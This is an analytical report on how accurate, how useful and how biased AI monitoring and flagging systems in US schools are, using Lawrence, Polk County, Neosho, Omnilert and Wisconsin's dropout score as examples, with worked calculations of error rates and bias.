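Low precision also matters less when the response is mild. Spittal and colleagues were worried about costly treatment going to the wrong people. If a false alarm leads only to a short, kind talk with a counselor, a school could reasonably accept five or even twenty false alarms for each student it helps. That many would be much harder to accept if the response were a police visit.

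### What Lawrence and Polk County recorded

Most outsiders can't find out how precise these systems are in practice. Lurye reported that technology companies closely guard figures such as the rate of false alerts, so the public sees them only if a school keeps its own records, as Lawrence did to some extent.

Gaggle went live across the district on November 20, 2023. By mid-December it had made 408 "detections", 188 of which became alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. About 95% of the alerts were in a non-urgent category, Questionable Content, and nine were in the urgent category, Potential Student Situations.

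The district was still running its old content filter alongside Gaggle, and the filter produced 546,572 keyword matches in the same weeks. A district spokesperson, Julie Boyle, said a large majority of those were false and that Gaggle was more accurate. Gaggle made less work for staff, but the drop from half a million matches to 408 detections doesn't show how many students in real trouble were among the matches that Gaggle did not flag. The district could have learned something about this by having staff read a random sample of those matches.

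The longer record covers ten months and more than 1,200 alerts. Lurye reported that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. That leaves a little over 400 alerts that staff thought raised a real issue. A precision of one in three would be impressive compared with the medical studies.

District officials said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means between 24 and 100, and all of them fell within the same ten months, only 2% to 8% of the alerts concerned an imminent threat. That does not mean the other alerts were wrong, because Gaggle looks for much more than suicide and violence, and even its urgent category includes drug abuse and harassment. The share of useful alerts could fairly be put at one in three or one in twenty, depending on what the district bought the software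 for.

The figures also describe a product that Lawrence no longer uses. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* (2026) reports that the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar tool, Managed Methods. Even while Gaggle was in use, the officials' change to its settings should have lowered the share of nonissues. The remaining alerts can't show whether that change also made the software miss more students.

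Some districts get far too many alerts for any such record to mean much. New Franklin, a Missouri district of about 400 students, uses a free version of Bark that has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That is at least 500 alerts per student. Staff there sensibly look for patterns and give priority to students who trigger more alerts, but nobody could investigate each alert well enough to say whether it was true.

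### Why "nonissue" and "acted on" are poor measures of truth

When staff dismiss an alert as a nonissue, they may be relying on the student's word, and young people tend to underreport suicidal thoughts. Wrongly dismissing an alert makes the software look less precise than it is. It also leaves the student's risk unrecognized, and the school now has a record that there was nothing to worry about.

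Lawrence had particular reasons to distrust staff's early decisions about alerts. School board member Ronald Gordon-Ross told the Lawrence Journal-World that mental health teams had received no specific training, and that some people started getting notifications without knowing what to do with them. Gordon-Ross, who had strongly supported buying Gaggle, added that state law requires a parent's consent before a mental health evaluation. A school might close an alert about suicidal thoughts without a qualified person ever assessing the student.

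Counting the alerts that staff acted on can make a system look more accurate than it is, because staff often act to follow a rule or out of caution. On December 1, 2023, Gaggle detected threatening language in a student's email account, and Free State High School in Lawrence went into a brief lockdown. Officials determined that nobody had made a threat, but the district announced that its safety system had "worked as intended". The district was probably right to lock the doors until it knew more, but the alert would count as a success in such a tally.

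A much worse case comes from Tennessee, where a 2023 law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that "we kill all the Mexico's" in a chat that Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother told Lurye that the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Her mother calls the remark wrong and stupid but says the context showed it was no threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the remark as a "teachable moment". A school can learn from the arrest how seriously the authorities took her words, but very little about whether anyone was in danger.

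The figures from Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, require similar care. Officers told the school board in public meetings that the district's safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Florida's Baker Act lets authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Dividing 72 by 500 gives about 14%, which could be mistaken for a measure of precision.

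The true precision could be higher or lower than 14%. The decision to take a child for evaluation comes before the evaluation, and the alert itself may have influenced it. The figures don't include what the clinicians concluded, and they leave out students who were in real danger but whose parents took them to a doctor voluntarily. A wrong decision can also do lasting damage. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

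The Polk figures are more useful for setting an upper limit on recall. If 30,000 of the district's students are in high school and they attempt suicide at the rate in the national survey, almost 3,000 of them would do so each year. The safety program received about 125 alerts a year. Even if each alert had identified a different one of those students, about 4% of them would have been identified. This isn't a fair measure of Gaggle's performance, because individual schools may have handled other alerts themselves and many attempts leave no trace on a school account. But a school board that heard only about the 72 hospitalizations could easily overestimate how much the software catches.

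### Evidence that the software prevents harm

A flagging system could be imprecise, miss most students in danger and still be worth having if it saves lives. Some staff are sure that it does. Tracy Clements, then a school counselor in Neosho, Missouri, was dismissive when a visitor came to her with an early version of GoGuardian's software. Within weeks she received an alert that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. Clements couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table.

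This is about as close to a confirmed correct alert as a school can get, and anyone weighing these products should take it seriously. Critics have stories too. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), which relays a New York Times investigation, includes accounts from students at a Missouri school of alerts about hunting trips and research into the Ku Klux Klan. Both kinds of story come from students the software flagged, and neither shows what would have happened without it. To measure a benefit, researchers need a comparison group of similar students whose schools did not use the software.

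GoGuardian claims that Beacon "has prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to the footnote, 18,623 is the number of students at risk whom alerts brought to schools' attention up to July 2024. The company therefore counts every student named in an alert as saved from harm. The estimate has no comparison group, and it is right only if every alert was correct, every student would have come to harm without it, and every school's response worked. If only 17% of the students were in danger, as in the two-tool example, the number falls to about 3,200, and some of those students would have been safe anyway because a friend or parent stepped in.

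Neosho at least has figures from before and after it adopted Beacon. The district averaged two student suicides a year before and had none in the four years after. If deaths occurred independently at that average rate, four years without one would happen by luck about once in 3,000 times, so something had probably changed. But Clements had also set up a communitywide mental health task force, and she credits the coping skills it taught as well as the software. A GoGuardian (2025) press release puts Neosho's earlier suicide rate at 30 times the national average. Suicides among young people sometimes come in clusters, and a district is most likely to look for help after its worst years, when the number would tend to fall anyway. To judge Beacon's effect, Neosho would need to be compared with districts that had equally bad years and did the same community work without Beacon.

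*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), by a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Bark, used Bark data to study 227 students with a severe alert for suicide or self-harm. The team matched each with five students at the same school who had similar online activity, 1,135 in all, and compared what Bark had flagged earlier. This kind of control group cannot show whether Bark benefits students. Students with at least five of eight types of earlier flag, such as cyberbullying, depression and profanity, had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert compared with students who had none. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 180.

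The outcome in this study was another Bark alert. Trained reviewers had confirmed the severe alerts, but the researchers had no hospital records or other evidence of what happened to the students. Part of the association may exist only because the same company's models flagged both the early signs and the outcome. The researchers also didn't know whether the controls were safe. In a 2019 national survey, 18.8% of high school students had seriously considered attempting suicide. At that rate, more than 200 of the controls would have done so, although they were mostly younger. The study cannot show whether monitoring helps, because Bark monitored everyone in it.

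*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a preliminary study by Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues for the research organization RAND, examines how schools run these programs and what people think the effects are. In interviews that RAND's researchers described in *Time*, one superintendent said the software can find students whom staff hadn't been worried about, which is the most plausible way for it to help. A teacher described a school that suspended a student in a mental health crisis. Interviews like these can reveal benefits and harms that nobody had thought to measure, but they can't show how common either is, and they don't compare outcomes with those at schools that don't monitor students.

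In February 2024, the researchers also noted that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they really were at risk, or counted at-risk students whom the software had missed. Gaggle alone had reported more than 235,000 alerts about self-harm and violence in the 2020–21 school year, according to District Administration, an education magazine. Boudreaux said in The Independent that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention without enough counselors. If so, even a very accurate system might save few lives.

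The strongest evidence for a benefit is a preprint from April 2025, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares 65 counties where schools had used Beacon for a sustained period with 1,236 control counties. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control counties' suicide rate from the change in the Beacon counties' rate, which removes any national trend that affected both groups equally. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower on average in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after adjustments for demographics and region.

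This study compares two groups of counties, which makes it much better evidence than the figure of 18,623. But nobody assigned Beacon to counties at random, so the method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Beacon. The pandemic years made that assumption harder than usual to rely on. Districts that buy a suicide-alert system and keep it may also be hiring counselors and setting up task forces, as Neosho did. The study has no group of counties that made the same other efforts without the software.

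The effect is also surprisingly large. County rates include young people at schools without Beacon. If half of a county's young people were in Beacon schools, and the software had no effect on the rest, the suicide rate among the monitored half would have to fall by about 53% to produce a 26.4% drop overall. That is possible, but it is a lot to expect from alerts that still depend on an adult having time to respond.

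GoGuardian has a stake in the result and seems to have taken part in the work. In a May 2025 post, GoGuardian (2025) wrote "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data", but acknowledged that researchers had not drawn causal conclusions. By September, the company had listed the finding in a press release as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

Researchers studying 988, the American suicide and crisis hotline, used methods that could help test the county result further. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, they compared states by how much their call volume had grown. They also found a smaller fall in suicides among adults of 65 and over, whom the hotline should affect less. To check for unrelated changes, they looked at cancer deaths and found no significant change. Researchers could run similar checks on Beacon. If suicides also fell among 30-year-olds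 in the Beacon counties, the cause was probably something other than school software. If suicides fell most where Beacon covered most of the students, the case for the software would be stronger.

Counting deaths can't show a single district whether flagging software reduces suicide. At a rate of 1 suicide per 10,000 people a year, which Spittal and colleagues use for the general population, a district of 10,000 students would expect about four deaths in four years. A 26% reduction would mean three deaths instead of four, a difference that often arises by chance. Suicide attempts are far more common, and students can report them in anonymous surveys even if no software flagged them. Golberstein, Zainullina and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of School-Based Mental Health Services on Youth Outcomes*, used 19 years of survey and administrative data to study mental health services in schools,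 and found that the services reduced self-reported attempts. A group of districts could study flagging software the same way, ideally by turning it on in some schools a year before the others.

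## Why bias is hard to see from inside a school

A precision or recall figure for a whole district is an average, so it can look good even when the software makes most of its mistakes about one group of students. Bias can arise in three ways. Some students may do more of their reading and writing where the software can scan it (unequal exposure). The software may be wrong more often about some students' words or images, even when it scans the same amount from everyone (unequal error). Or staff may respond more harshly to the same alert depending on which student it names (unequal response). All three lead to the same complaint, that the school keeps calling in the same kinds of students, but each needs a different fix.

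### Equal counts, unequal rates

Suppose, with invented figures, that a district has 2,000 students in group A, such as those still learning English, and 8,000 in group B, everyone else. In each group, 1% of students are in danger, and the software flags 80% of them. Its false-alarm rate, the share of students not in danger whom it flags, is 4% for group A and 1% for group B. Each flagged student sets off one alert.

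| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students in danger | 20 | 80 |
| Students not in danger | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 64 |
| False alarms | 79 | 79 |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 1% |
| Precision | 17% | 45% |

A group A student who is in no danger is four times as likely to be flagged as a group B student who is in no danger. A counselor who sorted the year's false alarms by group would find the same number in each, because group A has far fewer students who are in no danger, and might reasonably conclude that the software treats both groups alike. Counting all alerts would not reveal the difference either, since more of them concern group B (143 against 95).

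To notice this, someone has to divide the number of false alerts in each group by the size of the group. That requires a list of alerts by student, a record of what staff found when they followed up, and the number of students in each group. Each group's total enrollment can again stand in for its number of safe students, which gives rates of 3.95% for 79 out of 2,000 and just under 1% for 79 out of 8,000.

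The vendor often can't do this calculation. GoGuardian told two US senators in 2021 that its products do not collect demographic data on individual students, to protect their privacy, and so cannot link a student's activity to such data. Maass and colleagues object that the alerts still expose students to school staff, who know who they are. Both points are fair, but the company still has scores it cannot break down by demographic group, and the district, which has the demographic data, does not have the scores. The district could still compare false-alarm rates between groups, since it has the alerts, but it could not compare missed cases, which leave no alert.

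Staff at a single school may also see too few false alarms to notice even a twofold difference between groups. Suppose a school has 200 students from group A and 800 from group B, and the software's yearly false-alarm rates are 2% and 1%. On average, there would be 4 false alarms a year for group A and 8 for group B. But if the rates were equal, 4 or more of 12 false alarms would still fall on group A about one year in five. In a district ten times the size, the averages would be 40 and 80, and a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance if the rates were equal.

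School records don't identify some groups of students. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond "Fairness"* that measuring bias usually requires demographic data, and that collecting it can threaten the privacy of the groups already most exposed to surveillance. Schools generally record a student's race, disability status and progress in English, but not sexual orientation. A school that started recording it to check its software would create the list that many students fear. An anonymous survey is probably the best available way to check for bias related to sexual orientation, though the answers can't be matched to individual alerts.

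### Why unequal precision is not proof of bias

In the example, precision is much lower for group A because its false-alarm rate is higher, since the base rate and recall are the same for both groups. But precision can differ just as much when the software makes errors at the same rates for both groups.

Suppose instead that 1% of group A and 4% of group B are in danger, and that the software has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% for everyone. Group A gets 16 correct alerts and about 40 false ones, for a precision of 29%. Group B gets 256 correct alerts and about 154 false ones, for a precision of 62%. A safe student has the same chance of a false alarm in either group. Precision differs only because danger is more common in group B.

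The measures are tied together by arithmetic:

false-alarm rate = (students in danger ÷ students not in danger) × recall × (false alarms ÷ correct alerts)

The last term depends only on precision. If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the software raises no false alarms or misses everyone it is meant to find. Madaio and colleagues cite a 2017 result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that several common measures of fairness cannot all be met at once when base rates differ. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most, a choice that Madaio and colleagues describe as social and political rather than technical.

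Which kind of error a school worries about most should probably depend on how it responds to an alert. If an alert brings the police, the false-alarm rate matters most, because a mistake can badly hurt a safe student. If it brings a friendly conversation and access to a counselor, the school should worry at least as much about the group whose students the system misses.

### More scanning of some students

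Students whose only computer belongs to the school can't keep most of their private life off school systems the way students with their own laptop and phone can. GoGuardian scans every website visited on a school-issued device, sometimes including those visited at home. Maass and colleagues note that the student may not be the only person using the device there. If a brother uses it, his search can trigger an alert about the student.

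Software that is equally accurate for two groups can still wrongly flag students in one group more often, because students who write more on a school account collect more false flags. Suppose 33% of students who depend on a school laptop get at least one false flag in a year, compared with 10% of students who have their own computer. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B depend on school laptops, about 24% of group A and 15% of group B will be wrongly flagged. A vendor that tested its model on sample sentences from both groups would find no difference between them.

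To separate exposure from error, a district would need to know how much material the software scanned for each student. If one group has more false flags per student than another but the same number per thousand items scanned, the likely cause is that the software scans more of that group's material, and limiting scans to school hours might help more than a better model. If the group's rate per thousand items is also higher, the model or the kind of material it scans is worth examining.

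There is some evidence that schools monitor some students more than others. Maass and colleagues cite survey figures from the Center for Democracy & Technology in which 89% of students with a formal plan for a disability or learning difficulty said their school monitored their online activity, compared with 78% of other students. Because students reported this themselves, part of the gap may reflect greater awareness of monitoring rather than more monitoring. If alerts do help students in danger, heavier monitoring also has a benefit, because the software is least likely to miss the students it scans most.

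### Words that cause more errors

Unequal error is easiest to see in keyword lists because anyone can see which word matched. Maass and colleagues found that GoGuardian had flagged "pico" and "huevos", which are slang in Spanish but also appear in the names of dishes such as pico de gallo and huevos rancheros. The keyword "colon" matched biographies of Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish name is Cristóbal Colón. "Wang" and "Cox" matched surnames.

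GoGuardian dropped LGBTQ terms from its list, along with terms in languages other than English. The software still flagged pages on LGBTQ subjects, because such pages often contain "sex" or "sexual". Between February 15 and March 17, 2023, it flagged more than 75 websites in the Lake Travis district in Texas that had a word such as "transgender", "gay" or "queer" in the address. They included an academic paper on family rejection and suicide attempts among transgender people, and an article about what a federal law against sex discrimination means for LGBTQ students.

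Measuring bias would require dividing the count of 75 by all visits to such pages, then comparing the result with the share of other pages that the software flagged. These alerts came from GoGuardian's keyword matching, not from Beacon. But the example shows that deleting an identity word from a list may accomplish little, because other words that tend to appear with it can still trigger alerts.

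Trained classifiers can learn the same associations without anyone writing a list. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained to detect abusive comments in Wikipedia discussions. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the abusive comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, because people often used it as an insult, so the model gave high abuse scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Adding harmless examples that contained identity words such as "gay" reduced the problem without making the model worse overall, so a vendor that looks for this kind of bias has a reasonable chance of fixing it.

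Mentions of disability pose a similar problem, one closer to what schools scan for. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found that such mentions also raised a model's abuse scores. In the comments they examined, gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction came up disproportionately often in discussions of mental illness. A model trained on such text could learn to treat a student's mention of a psychiatric diagnosis as a sign of violence.

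Dialect affects how people label text as well as the words in it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied several collections of tweets that people had labelled offensive or harmless. Models trained on these tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. When the researchers told some labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, those labellers were less likely to call it offensive. So part of the error came from labellers misjudging unfamiliar speech. Beacon's labellers have mental health experience, but that wouldn't necessarily help them judge a dialect they didn't know.

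All three studies concern insults and abuse, and a model that looks for suicidal language might do better or worse. No vendor appears to have published the same kind of test for a school product.

Large language models use far more context than these older classifiers, but that hasn't reliably removed the problem. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models matching statements in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English about 69% of the time and speakers of standard American English about 62% of the time. The models they tested, up to GPT-4, are now several generations old.

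More recently, *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) tested four language models on ten psychiatric cases, in versions that left out the patient's race, implied it or stated it. The diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case indicated that the patient was African American. The amount of bias varied a good deal between models. Gemini showed the least and a specialized medical model the most. The study used only ten cases, and the scores relied on the judgment of two psychologists. Still, the result suggests that a school can't infer much from knowing only that a vendor uses a language model. It would matter which model the vendor uses, what instructions it gets, and whether it only sorts messages or also recommends what to do about them.

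### The finding that Omnilert "did not show any bias"

An investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education addressed bias in a school flagging system after a false alarm at Kenwood High School ended with police handcuffing Taki Allen, who is Black. The office had received complaints, including one that the algorithm "targets disadvantaged students and students of color more than other students". According to The Baltimore Banner, the office concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", on the grounds that the software does not consider a person's race or gender and focuses solely on a moving object.

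Software that never receives a person's race can't apply an explicit rule about race, but its error rates can still differ by race. A gun detector works from pixels, which vary with skin tone, clothing and the light in a particular hallway. The facial analysis programs in a well-known study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru also worked from photographs alone, and Madaio and colleagues cite the study's finding that the programs performed particularly badly on images of Black women.

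It isn't clear what set off this alert. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on Allen's bag of chips and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general's office attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. If lighting played a part, the contrast between a hand and the object it holds might also matter, and that contrast could differ with skin tone. This is only a hypothesis, but the statement that the software looks at objects doesn't rule it out.

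One alert could not show that the software treats students equally. The district has 9,500 cameras connected to the software, which has produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to law enforcement. Investigators could have compared the apparent race of the people in the false alerts with the race of students at the same schools. Neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* mentions such a comparison. WMAR reports that the office "found no evidence of bias", which is more modest than the headline and better suits an inquiry that didn't measure error rates.

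Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes the software is more likely to flag a Black person. A test could check whether its error rates differ by race. Davis also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. That concern is about how people respond to a flag, and their responses could be biased even if the software were equally accurate for all races.

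Allen and three other Black teenagers sued Omnilert, the county and its school board on November 17, 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law represents them, and its *Omnilert Litigation* page lists claims of unlawful stops and searches, inadequate school procedures and negligence by Omnilert. The page doesn't list a racial discrimination claim, although the committee uses it to urge other districts to examine the risk of racial bias before they buy.

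Maryland may soon know more from a state evaluation of weapon detection, described in the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The evaluation gathers data from all 24 local school systems, and its final report is due by December 1, 2026. But under the law behind the evaluation, the information collected is not a public record, so outsiders will be unable to work out false alert rates by group unless the final report includes them.

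### What Wisconsin could measure

Wisconsin's dropout score is a better source of evidence because every student's outcome eventually became known. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System estimated how likely each middle school student was to finish high school on time. The state could later check whether each student had graduated, including those whose scores had raised no concern. This made it possible to calculate error rates for each racial group, including the rate of missed cases. Districts can't do the same with systems that flag danger of suicide or violence, because they don't learn which unflagged students were in danger.

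Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave students a score from 0 to 100. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the score drew on attendance, days of suspension or expulsion, changes of school and test results from the previous year, as well as the student's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes". Those attributes included race. The system labelled students high risk if their score plus a margin of error was below 78.5.

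The news outlet The Markup investigated the system in 2023 and found that the scores might be giving teachers a wrongly negative impression of students, especially students of color. It reported that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, which summarizes The Markup's article, attributes those figures to a then-forthcoming study from the University of California, Berkeley.

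In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, a revised version of the Berkeley study, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) reported what looks like the opposite result. They compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with their later outcomes and found the predictions more accurate for non-white students. The scores were too pessimistic about everyone, especially white students. In groups with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students had scores closer to 60.

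Both findings can be true. In 2019–20, over 94% of white students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. Take 1,000 students from each group, and suppose the high-risk label has a recall of 40% and a precision of 30% for both. (About 30% of the students labelled high risk did in fact fail to graduate on time, while the recall is invented.)

- Of the white students, 60 won't graduate on time. The label finds 24 of them and wrongly marks 56 others, or 6% of the 940 who will graduate.
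- Of the Black students, 250 won't graduate on time. The label finds 100 of them and wrongly marks about 233 others, or 31% of the 750 who will graduate.

The gap is 25 points, even though the label means the same thing for both groups. Unequal graduation rates could therefore explain much of a gap like the one The Markup reported. The gap would still be harmful, because nearly a third of the Black students who graduated in this example would have entered high school already flagged.

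Whether a group is harmed by too many high-risk labels or too few depends on what the label leads to. If it leads to tutoring, the scores disadvantage non-white students, because a school that starts with the lowest scores reaches a white student before an equally at-risk non-white student. If those two students scored 35 and 60, both would still count as high risk, and only the order in which they got help would change. Closer to the cut-off, the non-white student could miss the label altogether. If the label mainly lowers teachers' expectations, students who are labeled high risk but would have graduated anyway have more reason to complain.

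Leaving race out of the formula probably wouldn't have solved either problem. Perdomo and colleagues found that information about schools and districts alone, such as size, budget and family income, predicted dropout almost as well as the full model. Among students in the same school environment, race and test scores were only weakly related to graduation. Since Black and Hispanic students are concentrated in particular districts, a formula that used only a student's school would still give the groups very different scores. Without data on race, the developers could not have discovered that the scores were off by different amounts for different groups.

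The evidence on whether the scores helped has changed since The Markup's article, which relied on an early version of the study and reported no improvement for students labelled high risk. The revised version, presented at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness in June 2025, compares students just on either side of the cut-off. It estimates that being labelled high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The label may well have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

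Civil-rights criticism continued through 2023. In September, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) described how the Center for Democracy & Technology had used the system as an example in arguing that existing civil rights laws should protect students from racial discrimination but were failing to. On October 12 the state withdrew the scores. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts it wanted to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention bias. In August 2026 the department still stated on its website that it was evaluating the system's future.

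Wisconsin's score is unusually well studied, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response to the scores. Researchers could measure unequal error, but not whether two students with the same score got the same help.

### Who gets into trouble

Surveys suggest that monitoring software gets some groups of students into trouble more often than others. In figures from the Center for Democracy & Technology that Maass and colleagues cite, 48% of Black students and 55% of Hispanic students said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble over something the software flagged, compared with 41% of white students. LGBTQ+ students were also more likely to face discipline. Of all students at schools with such software, 13% said that it had outed them or someone they knew.

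These figures justify looking further, but they don't show how large the inequality is. Students' answers about "someone they knew" depend on how many people they know and how freely those people talk. If 2.6% of all students got into trouble, a student who knew 20 others would have a 41% chance of knowing at least one who did, and a student who knew 30 would have a 55% chance. The gap between white and Hispanic students could therefore arise without any difference in treatment, or friends' reports could be masking a larger gap. The answers also combine exposure, error and response with any real differences in what students wrote.

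If staff treat alerts about one group differently, they can also distort the records that a district would use to check for unequal error. In the two-group example, suppose that staff are more suspicious of group A and wrongly confirm 30 of its 79 false alarms as real. The records will then show 46 confirmed alerts out of 95 for group A (48%) and 64 out of 143 for group B (45%). The software will seem slightly more precise for group A, even though it wrongly flags that group at four times the rate. The recorded false-alarm rates would still differ, at about 2.5% and 1%, but by much less than the true rates. A second reader who judged the alerts without seeing names could help detect this, though dialect might still reveal which group some students belong to.

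Students can also be treated unequally in schools without the software. There, teachers and other adults make the referrals, and for decades studies have found those referrals to be unequal. *The Color of Discipline* (Skiba, Michael and colleagues, 2002) analyzed a year of disciplinary records for 11,001 middle school students in one Midwestern city. Staff sent white students to the office more often for things like smoking and vandalism, which leave little room for interpretation, and Black students more often for disrespect, excessive noise, loitering and threats. Deciding whether a remark counts as a threat requires judgment, which a flagging system takes over or at least starts.

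Records alone can't prove that the students behaved alike, but an experiment can hold the behavior constant. In *Two Strikes* (2015), Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt gave teachers a description of a student who had misbehaved twice. Some teachers saw a name that suggested the student was Black, such as Darnell, and others saw a name that suggested he was white, such as Greg. After the first incident, the teachers reacted to both in much the same way. After the second, they were more troubled by the student they took to be Black and wanted harsher discipline for him.

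A serious argument for software is that it applies the same threshold to every student's words, whatever the student's name, and may pick up a quiet student whom no teacher had thought to refer. It also keeps a log, so a district can at least count its alerts, whereas a teacher's decision not to worry about a student is almost impossible to study afterwards.

But adults decide what to do about each alert, so any bias they have comes on top of the software's. For example, the software might falsely flag 4% of safe students in group A and 1% in group B. If staff then pass on 20% of group A's false alarms to the police and 10% of group B's, the police contact 0.8% of safe students in group A and 0.1% in group B, which is an eightfold difference instead of the software's fourfold one.

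The *Two Strikes* experiment also points to a risk in showing staff a student's earlier flags, as risk ratings do. A student whom the software scans more will get a second flag sooner, and the teachers in the experiment began to treat the two names differently at the second incident.

Unequal treatment after a report isn't inevitable. *Racial/Ethnic Parity in Disciplinary Consequences Using Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2018) examined Virginia schools where a team follows a set procedure to decide how serious a threat is. Among students who went through this procedure, it found no significant differences between Black, Hispanic and white students in out-of-school suspensions, transfers or legal action. The study covers only what happened after someone reported a threat, so it can't show whether the reports themselves were fair. A district that sent its alerts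 to such a team might treat flagged students much more equally, but its software could still flag the wrong students.

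## Why staff act on alerts they doubt

A counselor who thinks an alert is probably false can still have good reason to follow it up, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Setting a vendor's threshold involves the same weighing of likelihood and harm, but the person who opens an alert usually does it in their head and often in a hurry.

With *p* as the chance of danger, C_miss as the cost of ignoring an alert about a student in danger and C_false as the cost of responding to one about a safe student, responding is the cheaper choice when

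*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If staff count a missed case as 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for acting is again a 1% chance that the alert is right. An assistant principal who gives an alert a 5% chance of being right thinks it is probably wrong, but by this rule should still act on it. Some staff also trust software more than they should, a tendency called automation bias, but even a skeptic who weighs the two errors this way would act on the alert.

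The threshold for responding depends on whose losses count. A false alarm may mean half an hour's work and an awkward phone call for the assistant principal, but the student may lose days of school or end up in a police car. Suppose that adding the student's harm raises C_false from 1 to 10. The threshold then rises to 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%, so the 5% alert falls below it. If 5 of 100 such alerts are real, ignoring them all would mean a loss of 495 units. Responding to them all would mean a loss of 95 units if only the staff's trouble counts, but 950 if the students' harm is included. Staff who count only their own trouble from false alarms will therefore respond to every such alert, even though ignoring them all would mean a smaller total loss.

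These figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer. At a 5% chance of danger, there are 19 false alarms for every real case, so responding is right only if a missed case is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For someone who judges it 100 times as bad, even after counting everything a false alarm does to a student, responding is right whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%.

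C_miss should also include only harm that a response could have prevented. If responses work half the time, C_miss falls from 99 to 49.5, and the line on the fuller count rises to about 17%. Blame doesn't shrink in the same way, because a principal who dismissed the alert may be blamed even for a death that nobody could have stopped, whereas one who responded has at least acted.

### What a missed case costs the staff

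In January 2023 a 6-year-old shot the teacher Abby Zwerner at Richneck Elementary School in Newport News, Virginia. Zwerner sued Ebony Parker, then the assistant principal, for ignoring repeated warnings that the child had a gun. A jury awarded Zwerner $10 million, according to Michigan Public's *A former teacher shot by her 6-year-old student wins a $10 million* (2025). Parker also faced a criminal trial over her decision not to act, on eight felony counts of child neglect. A judge dismissed all the counts on the fourth day, saying "this is not a crime", as WTVR (2026) reported.

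The warnings at Richneck came from people, and a jury might give less weight to a warning from software that is usually wrong. But other families have sued over what schools knew. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the parents of an 8-year-old Cincinnati boy pursue claims that two administrators had recklessly mishandled bullying before his suicide (Walsh, 2020, *Federal Appeals Court Lets Lawsuit Proceed Against Educators in Student’s Suicide*). Campus Safety's *Parents of Antioch High School Shooting Victim File Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) describes a $700,000 claim against Nashville's schools, alleging that administrators failed to deal with the shooter's known history of violence and threats.

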